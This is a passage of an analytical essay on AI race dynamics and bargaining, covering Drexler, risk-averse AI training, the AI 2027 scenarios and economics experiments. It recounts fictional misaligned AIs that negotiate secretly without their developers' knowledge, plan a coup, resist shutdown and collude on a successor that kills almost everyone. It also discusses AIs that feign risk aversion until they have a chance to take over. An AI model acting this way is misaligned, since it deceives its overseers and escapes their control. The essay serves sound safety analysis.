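In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology and AI, gives the best-developed argument that a modest share would be enough. Suppose two actors each start with half of a stock of resources and value their holdings logarithmically, so every doubling counts the same. If the total grows by 50%, an even split multiplies each actor's holdings by 1.5, but an actor that takes 90% multiplies its own by 2.7. Measured in natural logarithms, taking 90% raises its gain from 0.41 to 0.99. If the total grows a thousandfold, the multiples are 1,000 and 1,800, and taking 90% raises the gain only from 6.9 to 7.5. Even an actor left with 10% would have 200 times what it started with.

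On this scale, racing for 40% instead of 25% is worthwhile only if q′ is above 0.84, assuming failure leaves people no worse off than today. A real catastrophe would leave them much worse off, which raises the threshold towards 0.90.

Raising the share from 50% to 90% adds 0.59 to the logarithm, however large the total becomes. Drexler therefore adds a psychological claim, that people judge outcomes relative to their current position and care more about doubling an ordinary income than about doubling a fortune. The break-even rule doesn't need this claim, because it compares the extra gain with everything that would be lost in a failure. Drexler also points out that people can satisfy some desires completely and that many people can use the same information at once. Desires for status and for power over others fit the argument less well.

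The size of the universe supports Drexler. About 10²² stars are within reach, and 1% of them is about 12 billion stars for every person now alive, so a party that needs 1% to get half of all possible value is already quite greedy.

The opposing view is that keeping only a small share of something so large is an enormous loss. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* counts about 4 billion galaxies that humanity could settle and that no one else is known to claim, and objects to giving almost all of them away. It adds that a tiny holding will shrink further as black holes evaporate and protons perhaps decay, which limits how long people and civilisations can last. So even someone with modest wants might care about having a larger share if they wanted to live for long enough.

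In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if it counts a wide range of futures as nearly ideal, and fussy if it doesn't. They think most plausible views are fussy. The simplest fussy view is linear, meaning that twice the resources, put to their best use, do twice as much good. They estimate that 20 billion galaxies are reachable, so on the linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the good that was possible.

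A limit on value doesn't necessarily change this, because the limit may apply to the universe as a whole, which probably contains a great many other civilisations. In that case, humanity adds very little to a very large total, so value rises almost in proportion to what humanity adds. For example, if value is the square root of all the good in the universe, and others already supply 1,000 times as much as humanity ever could, the threshold for racing falls from 0.71 back to 0.56.

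The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes, and be low enough for people to approach it. If the view limits good and bad separately, one star's worth of suffering can cancel most of the value of a civilisation spread across 10²² stars. If it subtracts bad from good before applying the limit, the view is easygoing, but Moorhouse and MacAskill find it hard to believe, because when vast amounts of good and bad exactly cancel, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one.

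Only some kinds of fussiness favour racing. A party that mainly wants to prevent suffering gains little from a larger share if the rival fills the remainder with misery. It would do better to use its leverage to secure a clause that bans suffering throughout the merged system. An AI that wants only paperclips might agree to this for little in return.

Even a linear party has to care about more than its share. *No Easy Eutopia* suggests that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, so one bad mistake can ruin it. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future has 3% of the possible value. A party's share would be one factor, and how wisely people used it would be another. Suppose racing raises the share from 25% to 40% and lowers q from 0.90 to 0.70. A linear party would accept this, because expected value rises from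 0.225 to 0.28. But if haste also leaves less time to work out what is worth doing, and people therefore use their resources a quarter less well, racing yields only 0.21, which is worse than not racing.

The main objection to linear views is that they justify wild gambles. On a linear view, a 10% chance of a future twenty times as large is better than a certain good future, even if the other 90% is extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future, which on a linear view is better than a guaranteed utopia confined to the solar system.

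Someone unsure which view is right needs a way to weigh them, and the choice of method can settle the matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two options:

| Outcome | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly ideal future | 5% | 70% |
| Good future limited to the solar system | 90% | 0% |
| Extinction | 5% | 20% |
| Dystopia | 0% | 10% |

The two philosophers give equal credence to a linear view, a view that limits how good and how bad a future can be, and a view that limits only how good it can be. One method of comparing these views sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on each of them. It strongly favours safety, because on the third view a dystopia is thousands of times as bad as the best future is good. Another method gives each view's values the same variance and narrowly favours safety. A third compares the views in pairs on the points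 where they agree, such as how bad suffering is, and clearly favours the upside-focused option. The philosophers draw no firm conclusion, but they suspect that the linear view should carry more weight when every option is better than extinction.

The human-aligned side is also made up of many people. If most of them wanted little and left the rest to a few whose values are linear in resources, the side as a whole could always use more. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider artificial minds with much stronger claims to resources than any human has. A human-aligned side that gave weight to such minds would have another reason to want a large share, though it might also have to count the claims of minds on the rival's side.

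### Whether a party can keep its share

A small share satisfies modest wants only if its owner can keep it. Drexler says defence can be stable even between very unequal parties, but he defers the full argument.

Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is a more general reason to expect shares to last. The assumption is that people with similar resources can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain "flexible" influence, meaning influence that is useful for many different goals. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player can't have a winning strategy in some symmetric games, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

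If the assumption is true, a percentage point of resources gained early is worth about a percentage point of the future. That makes early resources valuable, but it also means a small lead won't grow into control of everything.

The strategy-stealing assumption doesn't protect a party that chooses to grow more slowly than its rival. Suppose two sides start with equal resources and one side's double every six months. If the other pauses for three months and then grows at the same rate, its share falls to 41% and stays there. If it instead doubles every seven months, its share falls to 27% after five years and keeps falling. So under this assumption, a short pause for safety loses a limited share, but permanently slower growth loses far more unless the rival slows down too.

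In the comments on Christiano's post, Dai argued that strategy-stealing is better seen as a goal than as an assumption, and that working towards it makes sense only if people could achieve it without too much difficulty and would then get most of what they really want. Otherwise, Dai suggested, it might be better to seek an advantage big enough to stop unaligned AIs from arising, or to have governments coordinate to stop them. The first alternative resembles an argument for racing, and the second an argument for restraint.

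Dai also thought that an AI that defers to its users, including their mistakes and short-term wishes, might lose to one that plans without such limits. Christiano replied that the AI he had in mind would gather resources for its users, using everything unaligned AIs know about which resources matter, while leaving the users in control. He was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time, and gathering more resources beforehand would not prevent that.

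The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts this assumption. His 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?* distinguishes two dangers of competition. One is an ordinary arms race, in which every party would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement can help them all. The other, harder case is a rival whose values give it a competitive advantage. Carlsmith's example is a "locust-like" system that wants only to consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, whereas a party that wanted to use the galaxy, even to make paperclips, would not.

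Good values might also put a system at a disadvantage in more ordinary ways. A human-aligned system may refuse to lie or to cause suffering, and it has to protect fragile human bodies. It may also stop to think about what is right while a more reckless rival carries on.

If such a disadvantage slows growth, an early lead only delays the point at which a faster-growing rival catches up. Suppose people start with 99% of all resources and double them every seven months, while a locust-like rival starts with the other 1% and doubles its share every six. The rival catches up after about 23 years. Doubling people's starting resources would delay this by another three and a half years. The lead has lasting value only if people use it to stop the rival from growing or existing.

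Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need such limits, at least on locust-like values, but says they frighten him. Someone would have to enforce bans on certain kinds of AI, or caps on growth and military power, and this could end in tyranny or stagnation. The argument therefore gives people a reason to want power early, but also to worry about who will hold it. A developer that abandons its scruples to keep up may also win a share that no longer serves the values it set out to protect.

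A merger might not be possible with a locust-like system. Fearon's range of acceptable deals exists only because the two sides together lose by going to war. A system that enjoys building weapons and burning resources gains from war itself, and if it gains more than people lose, no deal is acceptable to both sides.

It is unclear how likely such rivals are. When an audience member suggested that bad values might be at a disadvantage just as often, Carlsmith conceded that his examples were slightly unfair, since he could choose whichever value system competed best. Real competition might never produce such a system. A commenter on the transcript put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%, and so expected unrestricted competition with locusts to reduce the future's value by only about 20%.

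Strong defences would make a small share safer to hold, but they might also give an advantage to whoever expands fastest. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that if solar systems are easy to defend, the first wave of the fastest probes could keep almost everything it reached. The parties would then want to agree on their shares before anyone launched probes.

### AIs that would settle for little

A developer could also improve its terms by making the other party easier to satisfy. *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper from Forethought, proposes training AIs to value extra resources less and less, so that they prefer $40 for certain to an even chance of $100. The suggested utility function is

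u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. Utility can never exceed 1, so no prize, however large, can make up for poor odds. The AI also doesn't become bolder as it gets richer, unlike a person with square-root utility.

Suppose a misaligned AI has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and is 51% confident that people would keep a promise to pay it for cooperating. If it is risk-neutral, it would cooperate only for about 98% of the universe. If it is risk-averse, with a risk-aversion coefficient of α = 0.01, it would accept $394, or a wage of roughly ten cents a day. An AI that was 10,000 times less risk-averse would accept about $3.94 million, which is still tiny compared with the value of a galaxy. But if the AI thinks a takeover is more likely to succeed than people are to pay, no offer is enough.

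A merger that both sides could verify would help with that last condition. If payment were certain, even an AI with a 95% chance of winning would settle for about $300. The human-aligned side would then get nearly everything whether or not it raced, so the argument for gathering leverage against that AI would no longer hold.

Some misaligned AIs may need few resources to satisfy, even without any such training. An AI might want only a high score on its tasks, and a developer could grant that score unless it caught the AI undermining the developer's control. The AI would have little reason to rebel unless it was more confident of winning than of continuing to receive high scores. However, satisfying this desire may make the AI work less hard, and any ambitious goals it also has would then have more influence on its behavior.

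In the paper's training method, developers offer AIs real gambles, reward the choices that match the formula, and let the AIs spend what they win. They might train on prizes below $1,000 and then test on prizes of up to $100,000. In early experiments by Forethought's collaborators, risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to hypothetical astronomical stakes. Nobody can safely test whether it holds when an AI has a real chance to take over the world, and an ambitious AI might imitate risk aversion until it had such a chance. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that such imitation is less likely than with other training goals, because caution about resources is simple to reward and an AI could learn it early, before it could scheme.

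The developer has to choose this training before it knows whether its AI is aligned, which is a problem for a merger. In the bargaining models, the more risk-averse party gets the smaller share, and an aligned AI with α = 0.01 would be extremely risk-averse. If it applied the formula to everything it held for humanity, it would take a certain $70 over a 50% chance of the universe, so a rival that knew this could offer it almost nothing.

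*Risk-Averse AIs* suggests limiting the AI's caution to its own wealth and paying it to take sensible risks with other people's. Hedge funds do this with their traders, who are careful with their own money but get bonuses that reward bolder bets with the fund's. An aligned AI paid this way could bargain hard for its principals.

However, the contract would have to survive bribery attempts. The paper argues that outsiders would struggle to outbid the developer because the AI would trust their promises less. But the verification that makes a merger possible would also make a rival's promises more believable. An AI that was 51% sure of receiving $394 from its own developer would switch sides for about $71 from a rival it trusted at 99%. The developer could protect itself by paying more and, above all, by keeping its promises reliably enough that the AI trusted it at least as much as the rival.

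## Written scenarios in which AI systems merge

Bargaining models leave out governments, armies and chip factories, but two long scenarios include them. In each, an aligned AI reaches a settlement with misaligned ones. The aligned side is stronger in both, but it gets most of space in one and only a quarter in the other.

### A deal that follows strength

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. The story splits into two endings in late 2027, when researchers at OpenBrain find signs that its best model is misaligned. In the "slowdown" ending, a committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds a weaker one whose reasoning people can read. The new model at first makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for the old one.

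OpenBrain loses its lead but gains compute. The US president has the five next-largest American projects sell OpenBrain most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. Its AI makes research 200 times faster, compared with 150 times for DeepCent's. American cyberattacks also slow China's progress by 40%.

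In July the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly offers a deal to the American one, Safer-4, without its developers' knowledge. DeepCent-2 is misaligned and wants to gather resources and do research forever. Safer-4 is aligned and bargains on behalf of its American principals. They set the terms by something close to a game-theoretic calculation. Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, so Safer-4 gets the rights to most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth, so it leaves Earth to Safer-4. It would also let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few more percent of space.

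Supporters of racing would argue from this that compute brings capability and capability brings a larger share. But "most" could mean 55% or 95%, so we can't tell from the story how much an extra unit of compute would increase a developer's share. The government gave OpenBrain its advantage by pooling compute that American companies already owned, after OpenBrain had slowed down, so the advantage didn't come from growing faster. OpenBrain's earlier lead presumably helped it get that compute, but a developer hoping to repeat this would need political backing at least as much as speed.

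The American lead also raises the risk of war. In December 2027 China fears that the lead will become insurmountable, asks for a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one, much as a declining power does in Powell's model. The talks fail because neither government wants to be seen giving in or believes that inspections would keep the other honest. The American president later chooses to race for outright victory, and both countries build armed robots until their AIs reach a settlement.

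### Whose share is it?

DeepCent's developers are also racing, but they get nothing from the share their compute earns. They suspect their model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind, so they choose an alignment method that they hope won't reduce performance much. The method fails, and DeepCent-2 bargains for itself. China's leaders see only a public peace treaty, and they lose power around 2030 in a coup that the AIs on both sides had planned for years. Premise 4, that the system holding the power will be aligned, fails for China, and China's spending on leverage benefits an AI that regards the Chinese population as a nuisance.

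The same lesson holds for the stronger side in the story's other ending. OpenBrain continues at almost full speed because DeepCent is only two months behind. Its lead grows to three months, and China offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause, but the Americans refuse because they are winning. By then both countries' best AIs are misaligned. In 2029 the two AIs arrange for a single successor to replace them. Its official purpose is to help everyone flourish, but its real goals are a compromise between those of the two AIs. OpenBrain's lead improved only its AI's position in that bargain. The successor kills almost everyone in 2030.

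DeepCent-2 cares little about Earth in either ending. When it bargains with Safer-4, people keep the planet because Safer-4 wants it and DeepCent-2 asks for little in return. When it bargains with another misaligned AI, neither system tries to secure Earth for people. An aligned system's presence in the negotiation may matter more than its strength for securing the things people value most and a rival values least.

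*AI 2027* does contain an argument for having a lead, since OpenBrain is far enough ahead to rebuild its model and DeepCent isn't. A lead has the same advantage in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But OpenBrain benefits from its lead by using it to improve safety, which a developer racing for the largest possible share would be reluctant to do.

Even Safer-4's share doesn't clearly belong to humanity. Ten to twenty executives and officials control the AI, and Kokotajlo and colleagues think this group could plausibly either give up that power or keep it.

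### A quarter for the stronger side

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two starting assumptions. OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and its misaligned model, Agent-4, resists being shut down. One competitor, Elaris Labs, falls behind at first because it keeps its model's reasoning readable. When government tests suggest that its later model, Elara-3, is more trustworthy than OpenBrain's, the president has OpenBrain sell Elaris most of its compute. In this story, a developer gains leverage partly by being careful. The scenario's author admits to being more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the group, which is partly why Elaris succeeds.

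By December 2027, Agent-4 is running in more than a dozen countries, and a second misaligned AI, Deep-2, has great influence in China. The two have built up large stocks of weapons but would probably lose an all-out war. They offer Elara-3 a deal, and it accepts.

| | *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | AI Futures Project, 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |
| Its side's power | Five times the rival's compute | Would probably win a war |
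| Its share of space | "Most" | 25% |
| Misaligned AIs' shares | DeepCent-2 gets the rest | Deep-2 50%, Agent-4 25% |
| Who gets Earth | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |
| Time needed to install the enforcing AI | Several months | About a year |

In the scenario, Elara-3 settles for so little because it considers war bad in itself, given the death and destruction it would cause, and because it is risk-averse. Like the people it represents, it would rather take a small share than risk losing everything. Its opponents have neither concern. They expect the United States to make them irrelevant if they do nothing, and they consider control of whole galaxies worth the risk of annihilation.

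The misaligned AIs divide their share between themselves according to power. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more compute and the trust of the Chinese government, which is far more powerful than any of the countries running Agent-4. Relative power determines the split when both parties are equally willing to fight, but not when one fears a fight much more than the other.

### How much fear would it take?

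The scenario doesn't use a formula to set its percentages, but the bargaining models help gauge how extreme the result is. Agent-4 and Deep-2, the two misaligned AIs, put their chance of a takeover at 10%. Suppose that this is their chance of winning a war, that Elara-3 has the other 90%, and that the two bargain as one party. They should then prefer any share above 10% to fighting, but the scenario gives them 75%.

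Ordinary risk aversion can't explain this. If war would destroy 40% of the prize, a side with square-root utility and a 90% chance of winning would refuse anything below about 49%. A side with nearly satiable values would accept as little as 8%, but it would lose very little by taking 25%. The scenario describes three-quarters of humanity's potential as lost forever. Either people would really feel that loss, and Elara-3 was more cautious than they would have wanted, or it represented them accurately and the loss is small.

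Aversion to harm is a better explanation. If Elara-3 valued each additional galaxy equally, it would accept 25% only if it considered the harm of war at least as bad as losing 65% of space. For 25% to be the Nash split, the harm of war to Elara-3 would have to exceed the harm to its rivals by 1.3 times the value of all space. That difference is large, but perhaps not absurd for a system that cares about billions of lives and faces opponents that care about none.

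On those numbers, more power would help only a little. Raising Elara-3's chance of winning from 90% to 100% would increase its share from 25% to 35%, if a war would still do the same damage. Halving the difference in losses instead would increase its share to about 58%. Better defences against Agent-4's and Deep-2's weapons would therefore have increased Elara-3's share more than better odds of victory.

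Supporters of racing reply that a large enough lead would also have prevented the damage. In the scenario, Elara-3 might soon have become superintelligent and easily disposed of its rivals. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, comments that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or that a third world war might have broken out. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 time their offer as they do because they expect American compute to overtake them, so a bigger American advantage could have made the confrontation happen sooner.

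One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario objects that the misaligned AIs would have to prove they had the weapons they claimed, after trying to hide them. This is a good objection, because Elara-3 has reason to doubt a threat it can't check, and it might also learn where to strike from any evidence good enough to convince it. The scenario says only that the message confirms what Elara-3 already suspected.

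### Consensus-1, the enforcer

In both scenarios, a new AI called Consensus-1 enforces the deal. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 design it together and make enforcing their treaty its highest priority, above any later order or attempt to retrain it. They also design chips that can run only Consensus-1. The two countries then replace their old chips with these at the same pace, under inspection.

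Replacing the chips gradually discourages cheating. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that a country that breaks the treaty when 30% of its chips are new has to fight both that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its opponent's. Later in the process, hidden data centres help it little, because most of its own computers are required to find and expose them. The protection is weakest at the beginning, so the countries can replace their most important chips first.

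In Dai's 2008 proposal, two AIs build a third and transfer their assets to it. *AI 2027* adds the hardware and uses the idea in two forms. In the race ending, Consensus-1 inherits the goals of both its makers, so this is a full merger. In the slowdown ending, the shared AI is closer to a referee, binding both sides to a division of space in which each pursues its own goals within its part.

The aligned AIs tell the White House everything, and American leaders approve the deals. In doing so, the leaders agree to give up some of their control, which is one answer to the worry that a system people can correct can't also bind itself to a partner. They would have to be very sure of the terms, since later governments couldn't change them.

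The scheme also depends on solving alignment. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that developers who can make a superintelligence follow a specification can also make it follow a treaty, but nobody can do this today. In the 2026 scenario, even the AIs are not entirely sure they have built their agreement into Consensus-1 correctly.

In that scenario, the new chips take almost a year to make, and in the first months the countries can verify the deal only by crude means. They switch off about 90% of the world's AI compute, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips so that nobody can train a model on them, and try to keep undeclared compute below 5% of the total. The economy suffers badly, and the deal could collapse at any time. Even these measures work only because people had invested in verification beforehand. A developer preparing for a merger could do this verification work without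 racing, and it would be just as useful for a pause.

### How far to trust the stories

Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments, companies and AIs, and on comments from more than 100 people. Working through events in this detail can reveal steps that an abstract argument skips. Kokotajlo says he had not carefully considered how two misaligned AIs might cooperate in these circumstances until he read the 2026 scenario. He finds its treaty "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic", but takes it seriously because similar things happen quite often in the group's exercises. But how often players reach a deal in a game is weak evidence about real governments, and even weaker evidence about superintelligences.

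The two scenarios are not independent evidence that AIs would merge. The 2026 scenario takes Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*, and two *AI 2027* authors helped choose its events. Its author also tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author doesn't know whether that reflects something about the world or a lack of imagination. Scott Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his essay on value handshakes had described much the same bargain seven years earlier.

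The writers also chose their endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending second, to show the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. They say it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. The 2026 author thought the deal could plausibly fail and lead to world war, but wrote the version in which it holds, partly because that was easier to model.

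The difference between "most" and 25% therefore comes from the scenarios' different assumptions. *AI 2027* does not describe Safer-4 as particularly afraid of war or of losing everything. If Safer-4 had Elara-3's fears, it might have settled for much less despite its fivefold advantage in compute. A developer that expects a merger would need to know its own system's and its rival's attitudes to risk and harm before it could estimate how much leverage more compute would provide.

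Kokotajlo and colleagues do not offer the deals in *AI 2027* as a plan either. They call the scenario a forecast and reject many of the choices in both endings. In 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group recommended a verified international slowdown instead.

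## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Economists have paid students to arm against each other and then bargain. These experiments test two claims behind the case for racing: that parties arm heavily even when they could settle, and that the better-armed party gets better terms. Two 2026 experiments with AI agents bear on another part of the argument, which is what separate systems lose by failing to act as one.

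### How much people arm before they bargain

The experiment closest to the arming models is in Clarke and Sopher's *Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (2017). In it, 107 students at Rutgers University played twelve rounds with randomly chosen partners. In the basic version, both players started with five units and decided how many to spend on "defense". Whatever they didn't spend, plus one extra unit, became a pie to divide. Each player then demanded part of the pie. If the demands added up to more than the pie, either player could give in. If neither did, a lottery gave one of them the whole pie, with odds in proportion to their defense spending. Each unit was worth $2, and players were paid for one randomly drawn round.

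Selfish, risk-neutral players should spend three units each on arms. The students spent 3.33 on average, which isn't significantly more. An unarmed pair would have had 11 units to divide, but a pair spending the average amount had only 4.3, so arming used up about 60% of the total. When Clarke and Sopher changed the lottery so that extra arms improved the odds more steeply, the prediction rose to four units, but average spending stayed at 3.3.

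In other sessions one player started with seven units and the other with three, the same proportions as the 1.4 and 0.6 units in Garfinkel and Syropoulos's contest, where both parties spend the same amount on arms. The richer students spent an average of 4.38 units on arms and the poorer ones 2.12, although the model predicts equal spending here too. The poorer students used a larger fraction of their resources, 71% compared with 63%, but the richer player, with 70% of the resources, still had a 67% chance of winning a fight at these averages. Wealth therefore gave players more power than the model predicts, which is a point in favour of gathering resources early.

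*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) reports an older experiment with results more favourable to the poorer side. In it, 279 people chose between production and fighting, without a bargaining stage. Most behaved roughly as self-interest predicts, though people who kept the same partner became somewhat more cooperative. The results also supported the "paradox of power", in which the poorer side gains ground because it has reason to put relatively more into fighting. According to *The Paradox of Power* (2008), by the same economists, the richer side gains ground only if conflict is decisive enough, meaning that greater effort makes victory much more likely. A contest between AIs might well be decisive if a small lead in capability were enough to win.

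Weapons can also make a fight more destructive. In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues ran an experiment with 108 people at George Mason University to test how this affects arming. Pairs disputed a resource worth 100 per round, and after each round there was a 75% chance of another. In the first round, each player bought up to five units of arms, saw what the other had bought, and chose to settle or fight. A settlement divided the resource in proportion to arms, but both players had to pay for their arms every round. A fight permanently gave one player whatever was left of the resource, and neither had to pay for arms again.

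| What a fight destroyed | Price of a unit of arms | Units predicted | Units bought | Choices to fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per unit of arms | 10 | 2 | 3.03 | 37.5% |
| 10 per unit of arms | 30 | 1 | 1.99 | 55% |
| 10 in total | 10 | 5 | 3.85 | 72% |
| 10 in total | 30 | 3 | 2.65 | 70% |

People bought more arms than predicted when arms made fights more destructive, and fewer than predicted when they didn't. If both players bought three units at the lower price and then settled, each earned 20 per round, compared with 50 from an unarmed split. Either player could start a fight by refusing to settle, so if partners chose independently, about 61% of pairs would have fought even in the most peaceful version.

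In the more destructive version, a fight destroyed the whole resource if both players had bought five units. This is the experiment's closest equivalent to a shared catastrophe, and the players could always avoid it by settling. But an alignment failure could happen during a build-up that both sides hope to end peacefully.

### Whether strength improves the terms

In Smith and colleagues' experiment, the rules gave better-armed players more, so the results can't show whether arms help in open bargaining. Clarke and Sopher were able to test this, and they found that starting with more units helped only because richer players armed more. Wealth that players left in the common pie brought them no extra bargaining power. Even so, richer players got less on average than their odds in a fight would have given them, and were more likely than poorer players to make modest demands.

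*Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015) assigned players their strength instead of letting them buy it. In the experiment, 288 students in Munich bargained over a prize of 549 points, worth about €11. If talks failed, both players spent points on a contest for the prize, and the stronger player paid less for the same effort. In some sessions the software proposed the Nash split, which took effect only if both players accepted it. In others each player named a demand.

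| | Nearly equal strength | Very unequal strength |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player's share under the Nash split | 56% | 78% |
| Fights when the software proposed that split | 34% | 36% |
| Fights when players named their own demands | 27% | 53% |
| Stronger player's average share when those demands fitted | 49% | 57% |
| Weaker player's average share when those demands fitted | 49% | 32% |

Strength improved the terms, but by much less than Nash's rule implies. In very unequal pairs, the stronger player averaged 312 points from settling and 318.5 from fighting. The weaker player averaged 178 from settling and about 3 from fighting. So nearly all the benefit of settling went to the weaker player.

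Counting both settlements and fights, the stronger player in a very unequal pair still did better, averaging about 315 points, compared with about 230 for players in nearly equal pairs. But this advantage depends on fights leaving some of the prize intact. If every fight had destroyed the whole prize and people had bargained in the same way, the much stronger player would have averaged only 146 points and the slightly stronger one 197. The calculation exaggerates the danger, since people would presumably be more careful if a fight meant losing everything, but it shows how a party can gain leverage and still end up worse off, because the extra strength also makes agreement less likely.

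The pattern of refusals suggests that a division rule would be hard to impose. When the software proposed a 78–22 split to very unequal players, the weaker one refused 33% of the time and the stronger one 9%. When it proposed a 56–44 split to very unequal players, the stronger one refused 45% of the time. When it proposed an even split to nearly equal players, the slightly stronger one refused 35% of the time. Rules that discount power, such as equal sacrifice, would probably meet the same resistance from the stronger player.

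Weaker players who refused gave up a sure 122 points for a fight that would earn them very little on average. Herbst and colleagues suggest that these players disliked ending up behind and preferred a small chance of coming out ahead. An AI that cared only about its own paperclips would have no such motive, so two such AIs might accept lopsided terms more readily than students do.

Schaller and Skaperdas (2019), in *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, cite an experiment with alternating offers in which greater inequality in power did not lead to more fighting. In their own model, a much stronger party has a reason to choose war before anyone has armed. Against a weak opponent, it may need to invest less beforehand for a war than for a bargain, and its chance of winning may be higher than the share it would get by bargaining. They point out that the earlier experiments on unequal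 power don't test this mechanism. The mechanism is closer than those experiments to the situation of AI developers, who have to build before they bargain.

### What makes people settle

A merger would bind both parties. In *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) measured the value of binding agreements. In their experiment, 104 American students competed in pairs for a prize of 60 francs, or $2. In some sessions, one player could first offer to pay the other to stay out of the contest. A player who accepted the money had to stay out in the binding version, but could still fight in the non-binding version.

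| | No offers | Non-binding offers | Binding offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offer | – | 11.0 | 26.2 |
| Fights avoided | 0% | 14% | 68% |
| Spending per player in a fight | 29.3 | 24.0 | 26.5 |
| What the pair had left, out of 60 | 1.4 | 18.7 | 42.8 |

Without offers, the players spent almost the prize's full value fighting for it, about twice as much as the model predicts. Clarke and Sopher cite a review in which 28 of 30 contest experiments found significant overspending. The students in their own experiment came much closer to the prediction, perhaps because they armed before talks and every unit they spent left less to divide. Their budget of five units also limited how much they could overspend.

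Binding offers prevented most of the waste, but 32% of the players who received one refused it. In theory, the proposer could offer 15 francs and keep 45, but the average accepted offer was 27.7, which left the proposer with only 54% of the prize. The right to make the only offer is very valuable in Powell's simplest game, but it was worth little among students because people refuse offers they consider unfair. Whether AIs would do the same depends on what their training has made them care about.

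Non-binding offers helped, although in theory they should have been useless because the recipient gains by taking the money and fighting. A few recipients kept the peace, and those who fought spent less. This lower spending accounts for 61% of the improvement over having no offers. The result is mildly hopeful for voluntary restraint between developers, but most of the conflict remained. Kimbrough and Sheremeta warn that the results might change if players armed before they bargained, as AI developers do.

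Players in Clarke and Sopher's experiment also settled more often than predicted, avoiding a fight in 40% of rounds when the model predicted they never would. (The model predicted this partly because players could demand only whole units, and five units don't divide evenly.) A separate test with lotteries found no link between a player's caution and willingness to compromise, which is evidence against risk aversion, an obvious explanation. But Clarke and Sopher had kept the payments small so that people would be close to risk-neutral, so their results are little evidence of how a party that fears losing everything would behave.

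The cost of staying armed discourages settlement. Smith and colleagues adapted the design of an experiment in which 72 students chose to fight 27% of the time when the game was certain to end after one round, and 66% of the time when there was a 75% chance of another. Players who stayed at peace had to pay for arms in every further round, whereas one fight ended the expense. Tingley argues that a long future also makes war more likely when one side expects its bargaining strength to decline. Both results fit Powell's account of how an armed truce can break down.

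Trade may help less than Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model suggests. Abbink (2019) reports an experiment in which players could stockpile weapons, and the one with more could pay to strike, almost wiping out the other's future earnings. Opportunities to trade made confrontation less likely but didn't necessarily prevent costly arms races. Players also kept the peace when their power was balanced, much as Herbst and colleagues' students did when they were nearly equal and named their own demands. Deterrence worked better when players could not observe each other's stockpiles. That counts against the assumption that openness always makes restraint easier, though a player who can't see a rival's weapons also can't verify a promise to disarm.

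Parties can also avoid a fight by settling with a random draw. In an experiment by Sheremeta and co-authors, having this option reduced fights both between roughly equal players and between very unequal ones. Dai's merged AI had no reason to toss a coin, but an outside device that both parties trust could do it instead.

### One AI agent for everyone, or one each

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent that served several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. The single agent, which the paper calls a coordinator, is a rough analogue of a merged system. The 77 scenarios covered four settings in which users' requests competed for something scarce, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. Up to five models were tested in each setting: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.6-sol,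 and Qwen3.8-max. The table gives results for the two Claude models in three of the settings, with teams whose agents could message each other.

| Setting and measure | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget: value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes: value released, compared with the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
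| Clinic: urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, the coordinator met a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did.

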